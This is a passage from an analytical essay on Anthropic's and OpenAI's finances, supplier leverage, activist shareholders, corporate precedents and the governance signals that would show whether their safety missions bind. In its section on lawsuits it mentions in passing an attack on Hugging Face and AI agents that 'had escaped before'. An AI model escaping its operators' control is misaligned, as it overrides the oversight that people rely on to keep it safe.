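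SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, can also cancel. By giving notice, it could withdraw computing power worth $37 billion a year within three months. This gives SpaceX some influence over Anthropic even if it never mentions the option.

Another $209.5 billion of commitments, due after September 2027, is conditional or can be terminated. If Anthropic avoided paying $80 billion of this before 2031, the shortfall in the 30% case would disappear. But Anthropic doesn't control all the conditions. Some of the contracts lapse if a supplier fails to obtain financing, buildings or permits, so Anthropic could lose capacity it needs or remain committed to capacity it doesn't need.

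### What is known about OpenAI's finances

The same test is much rougher for OpenAI, because its filing is confidential and the best accounts are for 2025. The company had an operating loss of $20.9 billion that year. Investors committed $122 billion in March 2026, though some of it came with conditions. If all the money had arrived and the annual loss had stayed the same, it would have lasted almost six years. A 30% fall in revenue with no change in costs would have shortened that to a little under five years.

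Those figures are reassuring only because they assume OpenAI's costs stay at their 2025 level. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030, an average of $120 billion a year. With revenue of $60 billion a year, OpenAI would lose $60 billion a year before paying any staff, and $122 billion would last about two years. If revenue were 30% lower, the money would last about 19 months.

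OpenAI can change a spending target more easily than a contract, and it has done so since November 2025, when Sam Altman spoke of about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years. Still, OpenAI will probably need new money sooner than Anthropic, and it may not get that money on the original terms, because investors reduced their commitments this autumn. Anthropic has already listed, while OpenAI may have to list partly because it needs cash.

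### Suppliers who own shares

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, before slight dilution by the extra shares sold in the offering. Contracts capped Amazon's stake at 12%, but Amazon can waive the cap. Like the suppliers that bought stock in the private sale, both companies hold non-voting shares, so their power comes from their contracts.

In the most complicated arrangement, Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help pay for a five-year lease of Google-designed AI chips worth $125.2 billion. Anthropic would borrow by issuing notes, which it can use only to pay its rent to Broadcom. According to Rijo, new notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic repaid nothing for five years, a $10 billion debt would grow to $15.6 billion at 9% and $19.0 billion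 at 13%.

A default would be worse, because certain missed payments or broken promises could make a substantial part of the lease due immediately, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. It could also restrict Anthropic's use of the $42 billion loan. If half of the lease became due immediately, Anthropic would owe $62.6 billion, more than half of what it would have left in September 2028 in the 30% case. Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's two roles create potential conflicts of interest.

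The money Google and Amazon have offered Anthropic would be harder to get if Anthropic were short of funds. Google will provide up to $10 billion more, but it can defer part of this if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon will provide a further $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as the two companies bring new computing capacity into use. AMD will invest up to $2.5 billion more as Anthropic deploys AMD's chips. None of these conditions is about safety, but a company that needs to reach a revenue target by a certain date has a reason to release its next model before then. The targets are blacked out in the published contracts.

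In practice, suppliers might be lenient. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $219 billion at the offering price, twice the minimum Anthropic must pay it under their contract, so Amazon would lose more from a collapse than it could collect. It would probably agree to delay payments before forcing a default. Zinner also cautions that suppliers' having these rights does not show that any of them has used the rights to pressure Anthropic.

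In return for leniency, a supplier that also sells Anthropic's models might ask for earlier access to new models or fewer restrictions on customers. These requests would look like ordinary business negotiations and would probably not reach a shareholder vote.

OpenAI, too, buys from its own investors. It paid close to half of its 2025 costs to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. Amazon and Nvidia, two of the biggest investors in its $122 billion funding round, also sell it computing power or chips.

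### The case that a full bank account protects the mission

Anthropic's defenders can argue the opposite, that the company raised money while investors were eager so that it won't have to plead for it when they are not. Mowshowitz pointed out that by October it still had nearly all of the $141 billion it had raised. Its operations also generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026. If holding back a model cost $3 billion in lost sales, that would be a little over 1% of its $249 billion.

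The listing also freed Anthropic from some conditions on its funding. Purchases of $10 billion by Google and $2.5 billion by AMD replaced money the two companies had promised only if Anthropic met certain targets. Anthropic now has that $12.5 billion whatever happens to its revenue. Public shareholders cannot ask for their money back, unlike OpenAI's investors in 2024.

This argument is strong for the next year or two. Nobody can plausibly tell Anthropic's directors today that the company will fail unless it releases a model this month. If it rushes a release in 2027, the reason will more likely be competition, the share price or the executives' judgment than a lack of cash.

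Anthropic's cash reserves protect it less from investor pressure as it spends them on computing. It raised the money mainly to build faster, and the protection would last only if its directors decided to keep some of it unspent. The reserves would also help whoever controls the company, whether cautious executives refusing investors' demands or reckless ones ignoring everyone else.

### What would give way first

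Safety research is probably the easiest thing to cut, because customers don't notice and no contract requires it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. Fortune later reported that the team never received that much and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, after the team's leaders resigned. The company was growing quickly at the time, so a shortage of funding would presumably make such a promise even harder to keep.

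Cutting safety research would do little to cover a funding shortfall, though. If Anthropic spent 5% of its $70.7 billion in computing payments on safety and halved that share, it would free up $1.8 billion, about 4% of the first-year shortfall in the 30% case. Executives may cut safety research anyway, since they can do so without asking anyone and the harm would take years to show.

Labs would probably come under pressure to release models sooner next. A new model is the fastest way to raise revenue, and executives can shorten testing by a few weeks without changing any written policy. In the months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's managers kept to their schedule despite employees' warnings, even though money was less of a worry then than it would be in a slump.

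Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the third-quarter rate, that is $3.4 billion to $4.7 billion a year. Anthropic could keep some of that revenue by looking less carefully for violations. It could also accept government contracts on terms it has refused before, which would be more visible.

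Formal commitments would change more slowly because outsiders read them. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without being short of money, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the company calls the replacement goals nonbinding.

The voting structure would probably change last, because an investor rescuing the company who wanted board seats would need consent from the foundation at OpenAI and probably from the trust's directors at Anthropic. The easiest cuts are therefore the ones the foundation and the trust are least likely to hear about.

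Anthropic's trustees could ask for the safety budget and the record of shortened tests, and tell their directors to insist on both. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release that managers had rushed, but it might have no say over the research budget. Neither body could supply the missing money, and even the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly stock that would lose value in the same slump.

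A crisis would also give OpenAI's directors their best chance to argue that the mission depends on revenue from a release. Christiano and Kolter could answer that a responsible company would sell assets or cancel data centers first, but the other directors could outvote them.

If the money ran out, bankruptcy could remove the mission bodies. Creditors are paid before shareholders, and a court can approve a plan that cancels a company's existing shares and gives its lenders new ones. Such a plan could cancel the trust's Class T share, the founders' Class F share and the foundation's Class N shares. The attorneys general would surely fight to preserve OpenAI's charitable purpose, but nobody in government has the same duty to defend Anthropic's trust.

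Neither company is close to bankruptcy, and the directors have more freedom to act now than they would in a crisis. They could set a minimum budget for safety research, keep a year of expenses in reserve, or refuse new contracts that tie funding to revenue targets. Anthropic's trustees could press for all three through the directors they elect. The company would find it much easier to agree while it has $249 billion than after investors have started setting conditions.

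## Activist shareholders and takeover bids

Activists who buy Anthropic's shares on Nasdaq pay other investors rather than the company, so they cannot attach conditions to the money as SoftBank did with OpenAI. They have to persuade, embarrass, outvote or sue the directors. Outvoting them is close to hopeless at Anthropic, where the founders have most of the votes, and would be little easier at a listed OpenAI, where the foundation appoints the whole board. The other methods can work, whether the activists want more safety or more profit.

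### Private talks and public letters

An activist that wanted to buy 2% of Anthropic before opening private talks would need about $44 billion at the company's early-December value. That is more than half of the roughly $76 billion that Elliott Management, one of the largest activist funds, managed in 2025. A much smaller shareholder could still get directors' attention if big funds agreed with it. But SEC rules forbid a listed company to give one investor important news before the others, so directors could listen to complaints about a delayed model but couldn't privately reveal its release date.

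An activist investor worried about safety might do better with Anthropic's trustees than with its executives, because the trustees choose directors and gain nothing from a higher share price. An activist who wants faster releases would find OpenAI's foundation more receptive than Anthropic's trustees, because the foundation's grants depend on the value of its shares.

If talks fail, publishing the demands sometimes works even against a founder who cannot be outvoted. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, which owned about 0.1% of Meta, published a letter telling the company to cut jobs and spend less on virtual reality. Within three weeks Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled more than half of Meta's votes, cut 11,000 jobs, about 13% of the staff, but he went on spending more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality. Meta's shares had fallen by roughly 70% in a little over a year,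 which probably influenced him more than the letter did. Anthropic's founders could protect safety research in the same way if they cared about it as much as Zuckerberg cared about virtual reality.

Safety activists wrote to Anthropic before it listed. In September SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked the company to delay its IPO (*SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*). New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, made the same request in an October letter to Dario Amodei, according to AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026). Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reported that Levine wanted Anthropic to first settle concerns about its governance, safety and pace of development.

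SOC Investment Group then wrote to the banks selling the shares, including Goldman Sachs, and on November 10 it urged prospective investors to be cautious. Combs (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* that others organized a petition and left protest messages outside Anthropic's headquarters, and that critics accused the company of retreating from its promises on regulation. Anthropic went ahead with the listing on November 19.

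These campaigners had little leverage because other investors were eager to buy whatever the pension funds refused. OpenAI may be more vulnerable to the same tactic in 2027 because it had trouble completing its autumn funding round. If demand for its offering is weak, a few large pension funds could lower the price by staying away.

### Shareholder proposals

A shareholder proposal is a resolution of up to 500 words that a company has to print on its ballot for the annual meeting. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a shareholder can submit one after holding $25,000 of voting stock for a year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. The company can leave out proposals about its ordinary business, so a proposal to set the release date of a particular Anthropic model would probably never reach the ballot, but a proposal for a report on how Anthropic decides when to release models might.

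Someone who bought $25,000 of stock in Anthropic's offering can first submit a proposal in November 2027, probably for the 2028 meeting, but the SEC's rule on shareholder proposals, Rule 14a-8, may be gone by then. On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule and leave the subject to state law and companies' own documents, arguing that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026). The public had 60 days to comment after formal publication, and the current rule applies until the SEC adopts a final change. According to Webb and Gambetta's *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (2026), opponents may sue to pause a repeal, and some investors fear a "race to bottom" in which states compete to offer companies the weakest shareholder rights.

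Most investors don't attend shareholder meetings and instead authorize the company to vote their shares. Under another change the SEC has proposed, management could more often vote those shares as it liked on shareholder proposals that are raised at the meeting but not included in the company's materials, unless the investor opted out.

Repeal would hurt safety activists more than profit activists. A hedge fund can afford to print and mail its own ballot materials to every shareholder, but a charity or a small religious investor usually can't.

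Attanayake (2026) points out in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* that shareholder proposals are rarely binding, though companies can feel pressure to take them seriously. At Anthropic, the founders can defeat any proposal by themselves. In *Anthropic IPO Live*, Wise (2026) quotes the company's warning that buyers of Class A shares cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote". A large vote for a proposal by outside shareholders would still embarrass the board, because companies must publish the totals and anyone can subtract the founders' share.

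If OpenAI were listed, an advisory shareholder proposal could pass even if the foundation opposed it. If the foundation owned 22% and voted against the proposal, supporters would need about 64% of the other shares. If Microsoft, with about 23%, also opposed it, they would need about 91% of the remaining shares. These figures assume that everyone votes and that OpenAI lists with one vote per ordinary share, which it has not yet confirmed. The foundation could ignore the result, but it would have to explain why it disagreed with the majority.

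### How AI proposals have done elsewhere

Investors have already put AI proposals to a vote at several large technology companies, and none of the five below passed. The last column shows estimated support among votes the founders did not control. The estimates for Alphabet and Meta are probably a little low because not every outside shareholder votes.

| Company and meeting | What the proposal requested | Support | Support excluding controlling founders |
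|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on misinformation from AI | About 21% | About 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | About 38% | About 38% |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on misinformation from AI | About 17% | About 43% |
| Netflix, June 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | About 43% | About 43% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on misinformation from AI | About 18% | About 37% |

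At Meta, Zuckerberg's votes made a sizable minority of support look small. Support also depends heavily on the request, and investors seem more willing to ask for information than to change how a company makes decisions. In 2024, only about 10% of votes at Amazon favored a new board committee to oversee the human rights risks of AI.

All of these proposals were mild. They concerned false information, workers and ethics, and none called for a company to stop training a model or give up revenue. A proposal that Anthropic publish its trustees' views on each major release might get about as much support as the one at Apple. A proposal to pause development would probably get far fewer votes, because it would slow the growth that investors had just paid to share in.

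### A contest for board seats

An activist could run candidates only for the three Anthropic board seats open to a general vote, and the founders hold a majority of the votes for all three. An SEC rule also requires anyone nominating rival directors to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. The Class A shares together carry only 49.9%, so the activist would have to send its campaign material to the founders too, even though it is trying to defeat them.

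Nobody could start such a contest at OpenAI under its present rules. Stokel-Walker noted that the foundation appoints every director, so shareholders would have no election where they could run a candidate. An activist might still campaign for a two-thirds vote to remove a director as a warning to the others, even though the foundation would choose the replacement.

### Lawsuits

Suits over how directors weigh safety against profit are hard to win. Activists have had more success claiming that directors made no real effort to monitor a serious legal risk. Delaware treats that failure as bad faith, so a company's charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages for it. Shareholders bringing this claim probably also don't need the minimum $2 million stake required to sue over balancing at a listed public benefit corporation.

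Boeing's shareholders brought this claim after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the case proceed because, on the facts alleged, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had not regularly discussed it. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

Founders' voting control doesn't block shareholder lawsuits. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet, but pension funds sued its leaders over antitrust violations, and in 2025 the company agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on legal compliance and to create a board committee for it.

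A listed OpenAI would be an obvious target for a shareholder lawsuit if it had another incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Lawyers would ask whether the directors knew that agents had escaped before and what they did about it. A similar suit against Anthropic would be harder to win because its board has a safety and risk committee, as long as the committee does its job. A lawsuit may be safety activists' best tool at either company, though it usually comes after the harm.

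### Pressing for a sale

Activists often want a company to sell itself, because buyers usually pay more than the market price. At Anthropic, a hostile bidder who bought every Class A share, including the founders', would pay about $1.5 trillion at $121 a share and still have only 49.9% of the vote. A listed OpenAI would be almost as hard to take over. A bidder who bought every share except the foundation's 22% still could not choose any directors or force through a merger.

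A friendly sale is easier to imagine. If Anthropic's founders wanted to sell to a large partner, they would have the shareholder votes and three directors. They would need one more director, probably the designated one. The board could consider factors besides price, but nothing obliges the founders to refuse a generous offer. Activists could then help bring about a sale by persuading the founders rather than fighting them.

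### Etsy and Danone

Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, was a certified B Corp when it listed in 2015. The nonprofit B Lab gives this certification to companies it considers responsible. The certification did not change the directors' legal duties, and ordinary shareholders elected the board. By 2017 the shares had fallen about a third below their offering price of $16. Black-and-White Capital, a hedge fund with about 2% of the stock, criticized the company's spending and urged it to consider a sale. On May 2, the day the fund published its demands, the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and announced that it would cut 8% of the staff. The investment firms TPG and Dragoneer were also buying shares. By the end of June the job cuts had reached about 22% of the staff, and Etsy later gave up its certification instead of becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC).

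Etsy had a staggered board, but this did not protect Dickerson because the directors removed him without waiting for an election. The investors had a reasonable case because Etsy's costs were growing faster than its sales. Its shares more than doubled within a year of the change. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the episode shows why it matters who chooses the directors. Etsy's directors had no trust or foundation to support them if they defended an expensive mission, and every shareholder who could vote them out wanted a better return.

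Danone, the French food company, had a stronger legal mission. In June 2020 more than 99% of shareholder votes approved its conversion into an *entreprise à mission*, a company with social goals in its founding documents and a committee to monitor them. Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive, told shareholders they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's responsibility is to make profits for its owners.

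Danone's shares lagged behind those of Nestlé and Unilever. Bluebell Capital, which held well under 1% of the stock, asked the board to replace Faber, and Artisan Partners, with about 3%, joined the campaign. The board removed him in March 2021, less than nine months after the vote. Danone kept its mission status and its mission committee, but neither had any power over who ran the company.

A similar change of chief executive at Anthropic could leave the trust and the public benefit purpose in place, with the new chief executive spending less on both. Investors cannot easily force such a change, because they cannot threaten most directors with removal as Danone's investors could. But Danone's board gave in before any vote took place. Directors at Anthropic or OpenAI could also dismiss a cautious chief executive who they thought was running the business badly, and the body responsible for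 the company's mission would then have to decide whether to object.

### The Hershey Trust

At the chocolate maker Hershey, the pressure for a sale came from the shareholder that could have blocked one, a charitable trust that supports a school for poor children. The trust owned about a third of the stock and controlled 77% of the votes. More than half of its wealth was in Hershey stock, and in July 2002 news broke that its trustees were looking for a buyer so that they could diversify.

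Workers and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, protested. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale, and a judge temporarily blocked it on September 4. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon the plan, turning down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum company Wrigley.

It is debatable whom Fisher protected. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, estimates from share price movements that stopping the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including roughly $850 million of the trust's that could have gone to the school. Fisher had defended the town and its jobs, which voters cared about more than the school.

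The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position, with nearly all its wealth in one company and charitable work to pay for. Its advantage over Hershey's trust is that it can sell its ordinary shares and keep control through Class N. Still, a buyer would pay much more for a company it could run, and the foundation's directors might one day decide that $500 billion for curing diseases would do more for humanity than control of OpenAI. California's attorney general would get notice and could go to court, as Fisher did, but might care more about jobs in San Francisco than about safety.

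Anthropic's trustees have no such financial temptation, but if they did behave badly, no attorney general would have Fisher's clear authority to intervene.

### Ben & Jerry's and its third owner

Ben & Jerry's got its independent board when Unilever bought the company in 2000. The board looks after the brand's social mission and chooses its own successors, much like Anthropic's trustees. After the dispute over sales in Israel, the board sued Unilever again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had stopped it from speaking out in support of Palestinians.

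Unilever then spun off its ice cream business as Magnum, which listed in December 2025. Magnum said that the independent board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, no longer met the criteria to serve, citing an audit of the Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation. It also introduced a nine-year term limit, which ruled out Mittal and two other long-serving members. Mittal called the audit a pretext. Term limits are normal in good governance, and Magnum may have had genuine concerns about the foundation, but the new rules also removed the people who had fought Unilever hardest.

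Magnum kept the independent board but changed who could sit on it. Someone who wanted to weaken Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee could do the same with a rule about conflicts of interest or required experience that happened to exclude the most stubborn members. This would attract much less attention than abolishing the body. Anthropic's trustees would be well protected if no one else can change the qualifications for trustees, which depends on the amendment clause in the trust agreement. OpenAI's foundation sets its own membership, so the danger there comes from its other directors.

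### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

The shareholder campaign at ExxonMobil is the best precedent for an activist with a public-interest case. Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund with about 0.02% of the oil company's stock, nominated four directors for Exxon's twelve-member board and argued that the company was unprepared for a world that burned less oil. It presented climate change as a financial risk, an easier argument to make after Exxon lost $22 billion in 2020. In May 2021 it won three seats, with votes from large pension funds and from the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Engine No. 1 spent about $12.5 million on the campaign.

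A similar stake in Anthropic would cost about $440 million, and one in OpenAI about $250 million. A safety fund could afford either, and might persuade large investors that a catastrophic accident would cost them more than a slower release schedule. Large funds own shares in nearly every industry, so a major AI accident could hurt the rest of their portfolios. But at Anthropic the fund could lose even if every outside shareholder voted with it, and at OpenAI there would be no board seats it could contest.

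The result at Exxon was also less dramatic than the vote. Exxon increased its spending on lower-carbon projects, but in 2023 it agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. Three directors out of twelve could not move Exxon out of oil, and Engine No. 1 had not really promised that they would. Three safety experts on Anthropic's board might achieve more, because they could form a majority with the directors appointed by the trustees.

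### Musk's offer for OpenAI's nonprofit

On February 10, 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for all the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, which was still planning to give up control of the company. Musk said OpenAI should go back to being the "open-source, safety-focused force for good it once was". He also owned xAI, a competitor, and was suing OpenAI.

Sam Altman replied on X with "no thank you" and a mocking offer to buy Twitter for a tenth as much. Two days after the bid, Musk's lawyers told a court he would withdraw it if OpenAI dropped its plan to convert and kept the charity's assets off the market. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected Musk's bid on February 14. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale and called the bid an attempt to disrupt a competitor.

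OpenAI's directors could refuse Musk's bid without consulting investors, because the nonprofit had no shareholders. They also had good reason to refuse, since a charity has to pursue its mission and selling control to a rival's owner could easily have worked against it. But the bid was awkward for them because OpenAI was about to decide what the nonprofit should receive for giving up control, and Musk had now offered $97.4 billion. The directors also had to explain why they wouldn't sell to him when they were preparing to hand control to investors.

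A week later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off hostile bids. Musk's offer may also have strengthened the case for leaving the nonprofit in control that May and giving it a large stake, though the attorneys general had more influence.

A bidder would now need the foundation's consent to take control of OpenAI, so Musk's bid is less useful as a guide to hostile takeovers than as an example of a bidder claiming to rescue the mission. If a rival made that claim, Anthropic's or OpenAI's directors would have to decide whether to believe it, knowing that the rival had the money to buy the company and an obvious reason to weaken it.

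### Whom founder control protects

Anthropic's founders can defeat both a hedge fund that wants to end safety testing and a pension fund that wants more of it. No share structure can easily block the first without also blocking the second, because a vote counts the same whatever the shareholder's reason for casting it.

Anthropic's defenders would say that blocking both profit activists and safety activists is worth it. Profit activists have more money and more practice, and most shareholders buy stock to make a return. If votes at Anthropic were open, for every campaign like Levine's the company would probably face several demanding faster growth. On this view, safety activists would lose little by being blocked, since they seldom win elsewhere.

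Critics answer that the trust's majority on the board was already supposed to do this job. The founders' share gives the founders control of the other three seats as well. Wise wrote that public shareholders must take the founders' good stewardship "on faith". Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, made a similar point about the trustees, telling Stokel-Walker that selecting five people for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders' share makes Anthropic depend in the same way on the character of its founders, who run the business and own large stakes in it.

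Google is a discouraging example. When it listed in 2004 with the motto "Don't be evil", its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, kept control. Ortutay recalled that critics have since accused the company of abandoning the motto. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, when Page and Brin still had about 51% of the votes, so no activist could have forced the change. Competition and the chance of government contracts are more likely reasons.

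The founders' majority protects the mission from outside investors but not from the founders, and the critics are right that it was not the only way to keep investors out. Anthropic could have given the 50.1% vote to the trust, which would have blocked every hostile bid and activist just as well. The trustees could then have elected all seven directors, and the founders would have had to persuade them. There are reasonable objections to that design. It would give four or five part-time trustees enormous power over a company they don't run, and investors might have paid less for the shares.

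Anthropic could give safety activists some influence without letting investors take over. For example, it could promise that the trustees will meet large shareholders once a year and publish a reply to any safety proposal that wins a majority of the outside votes. The founders would keep all their votes, and investors like Levine would have a way to raise their concerns after the listing.

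## Governance events that would show whether the mission binds

The best evidence that a mission binds would be a dispute in which Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee made executives give up money they wanted to keep. Nobody can predict when such a dispute will happen, and outsiders might not hear of it. Outsiders will usually learn less from scheduled events, such as Anthropic's first annual meeting.

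Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three settle conflicts in favor of financial interest, whatever their legal structure. Anthropic's founders disagree in the letter that opens their prospectus, where they say the company held back its most capable model until it had good enough safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors" (quoted in Gadinis, 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). If Lévesque is right, the most informative events in the table below should never turn out in the mission's favor.

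### Twelve events, ranked

A reader who starts out 50% confident that the company's mission binds should end up at one of the percentages in the last two columns, depending on the outcome. These percentages are rough guesses, made with the same method as for past conflicts. Events with the widest gap between the two percentages come first.

| | Event | Where it would appear | When | If the mission holds | If it gives way |
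|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI's safety committee halts a release that executives had approved | Testimony, leaks or company statements | Any major release | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | Directors elected by Anthropic's trust hold back a model at a stated cost | Quarterly results, risk reports, board minutes | Any major release | 83% | 32% |
| 3 | The trust removes a director, or picks one the founders oppose | SEC filing within four business days | Any time | 75% | 25% |
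| 4 | Anthropic's shareholders vote on weakening the trust | Proxy statement and vote count | The 2027 annual meeting or later | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | The trust and the nominating committee fight over the seventh board seat | SEC filing with the employees' vote | When the trustees next try to change that director | 70% | 30% |
| 6 | OpenAI asks to loosen the attorneys general's conditions | State records or OpenAI's public filing | Most likely before its listing | 60% | 25% |
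| 7 | OpenAI publishes the foundation's powers in its listing documents | The charter and contracts attached to the filing | First half of 2027, if OpenAI keeps to its schedule | 57% | 25% |
| 8 | Directors leave one of OpenAI's two boards | Company and foundation announcements | Any time | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | Founders leave the Founder LLC | SEC filings, sometimes months later | Any time | 55% | 40% |
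| 10 | Anthropic issues its first proxy statement and holds its first annual meeting | SEC filings | During 2027 | 54% | 42% |
| 11 | The OpenAI Foundation sells stock | The prospectus, then reports of share sales | At the listing or later | 54% | 46% |
| 12 | Anthropic publishes its next public benefit report | Anthropic's website | 2027 | 53% | 48% |

### Overruling the executives

If OpenAI's committee stopped a model for two months, that would be unusually clear evidence that it had overruled management, because Sam Altman or someone he designates decides on a release before the committee does. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, its own researchers had raised the concerns, so the committee may have had nothing to overrule.

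While OpenAI is private, no securities filing would reveal a halt. The public learned of the committee's two earlier requests for delay only because Zico Kolter testified about them in court. California's lawsuit could produce more such testimony, though these cases often take years. The worst outcome would be a release over Kolter's or Paul Christiano's objection, especially if one of them then resigned.

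The most visible power of Anthropic's trust is to remove a director. The trust has had the right to elect four directors only since February 2026, according to Zinner, so it has little record of using its majority. A listed company must report within four business days that a director has joined or left. If a director quits over a disagreement about the company's policies, the company must also describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. Anthropic was still private when Jay Kreps left its board in May, and loops could only presume that he had a conflict of interest.

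If Anthropic's trustees remove a director, the reason matters more than the removal itself. A reader who is 50% confident that the company's mission binds should become about 75% confident if the trustees replace a director who voted to release a model against testers' advice, and the new director is stricter. That confidence should barely change if they replace someone for missing meetings. It should fall to about 25% if they try to remove a director for being too lenient and back down after the founders complain.

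It will often be hard to tell whether the founders opposed a new director, because they have no formal say over three of the trust's four seats and so would have no official way to record an objection. Trustees are not directors, so Anthropic would not have to explain a trustee's resignation as it would a director's. A trustee could leave in protest at the end of a one-year term, and the public might see only a new name on the website.

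A dispute over the seventh seat would leave a better record. If the nominating committee rejected the trustees' candidate, employees would decide with their Class E shares, and Anthropic would probably have to publish the vote count within four business days. A win for a strict candidate would show that the trustees could get a dependable majority even when the founders resisted. If employees sided with the committee, the trustees could count on only three seats. Stavros Gadinis, quoted by Ortutay, warned that the trustees might be unable to remove a majority of the board, and that result would suggest he was right.

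The trustees might also drop a candidate before the committee formally refused. To outsiders, that would look like an ordinary appointment, so a lack of employee votes is little reassurance.

### Changing the rules

Anthropic published the trust agreement with its October 26 filing, four days after the Wall Street Journal article translated by Bilanz described the terms as undisclosed. This is weak evidence that the mission binds, because companies that list normally have to disclose who controls them. It would be slightly stronger evidence if Anthropic now published, without a regulator asking, any voting agreement that still affects the trustees or the agreement on what information they receive.

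Changes to the trust agreement will be more informative. According to Rijo, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. The SEC uses 99 for additional exhibits and 10 for material contracts, so Anthropic may have more freedom over when it publishes an amendment than it would with a material contract. A change that took away the trust's board majority would surely be important enough to disclose promptly. A small change to the qualifications for trustees might not be, even though it could exclude a stubborn trustee.

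If shareholders voted on whether to weaken the trust, the company would have to describe the proposal in the proxy statement it sends them before the meeting. The vote count would then show whether outside investors had supported the founders. If the proposal passed, a reader who had seen a 50% chance that the mission binds should lower that estimate to about 20%. If it failed, the estimate should rise only modestly, because someone powerful enough to force a vote had wanted the trust weakened. An amendment that let the trustees fill the seventh seat without anyone's approval would be much better news, since the founders would be giving up power they already had.

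At OpenAI, the nearest equivalent is a request to loosen the conditions that California and Delaware set in 2025. California would have to agree in writing to any change in its memorandum. The state does not have to announce a request, but journalists could ask for the correspondence. OpenAI's listing documents would also have to describe any change that affected control. OpenAI is most likely to ask before the listing, when banks and large investors may object to terms they consider unusual.

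If California refused, the conditions would survive, but the episode would still reflect badly on the foundation because its directors would have supported weakening them. That is roughly what happened in 2025, when state officials preserved the foundation's control. It would be better if the foundation's directors rejected a request from investors before it reached the state. A request to narrow the definition of safety and security issues would matter much more than a minor one, such as moving a reporting deadline.

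OpenAI's public filing should show whether the conditions are in its permanent documents. The company must publish it at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. Four things deserve attention:

- whether the new charter keeps the foundation's Class N rights in full
- how OpenAI defines safety and security issues
- whether it attaches the contract that gives the committee its approval right
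- whether it warns investors plainly that the committee can halt a profitable release

If OpenAI keeps all of these, a reader who saw a 50% chance that its mission binds should raise that estimate only to about 57%, because the state already requires most of them. The estimate should fall by much more if OpenAI quietly drops one.

### People and stock

Nine of the eleven directors of OpenAI's foundation appear to sit on the company's board as well. If four of them left the company's board but stayed at the foundation, six of the eleven would have no duties to the company, up from two. That would answer the critics' main complaint without changing any rules. If Kolter or Christiano left the foundation instead, the committee would lose one of its two members best able to question OpenAI's technical claims.

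After a listing, OpenAI would have to report changes to the company's board within four business days, but SEC rules would not require the same for the foundation's board. The foundation lists its directors on its tax return and reports whether it made significant changes to its governing documents. It could file its 2026 return as late as November 2027, so announcements and OpenAI's website will usually show changes sooner.

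Departures from Anthropic's Founder LLC are harder to judge. Under the terms Lichtenberg reported, the founders would lose control only after five of the seven had left. That could help the mission, because the trust would then be the strongest party on the board, but the first four departures would concentrate power among the founders who stayed.

A founder's retirement to run a charity would give outsiders almost no evidence about whether the mission binds. If two founders left because they thought Anthropic was releasing models too fast, that would be serious evidence that it doesn't, even if the votes came out the same afterward. Anthropic would have to report quickly if Dario or Daniela Amodei left their jobs. It might not have to report a co-founder's departure from a research role that quickly, so the first official sign that such a founder had left the LLC could be a note in the next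 proxy statement.

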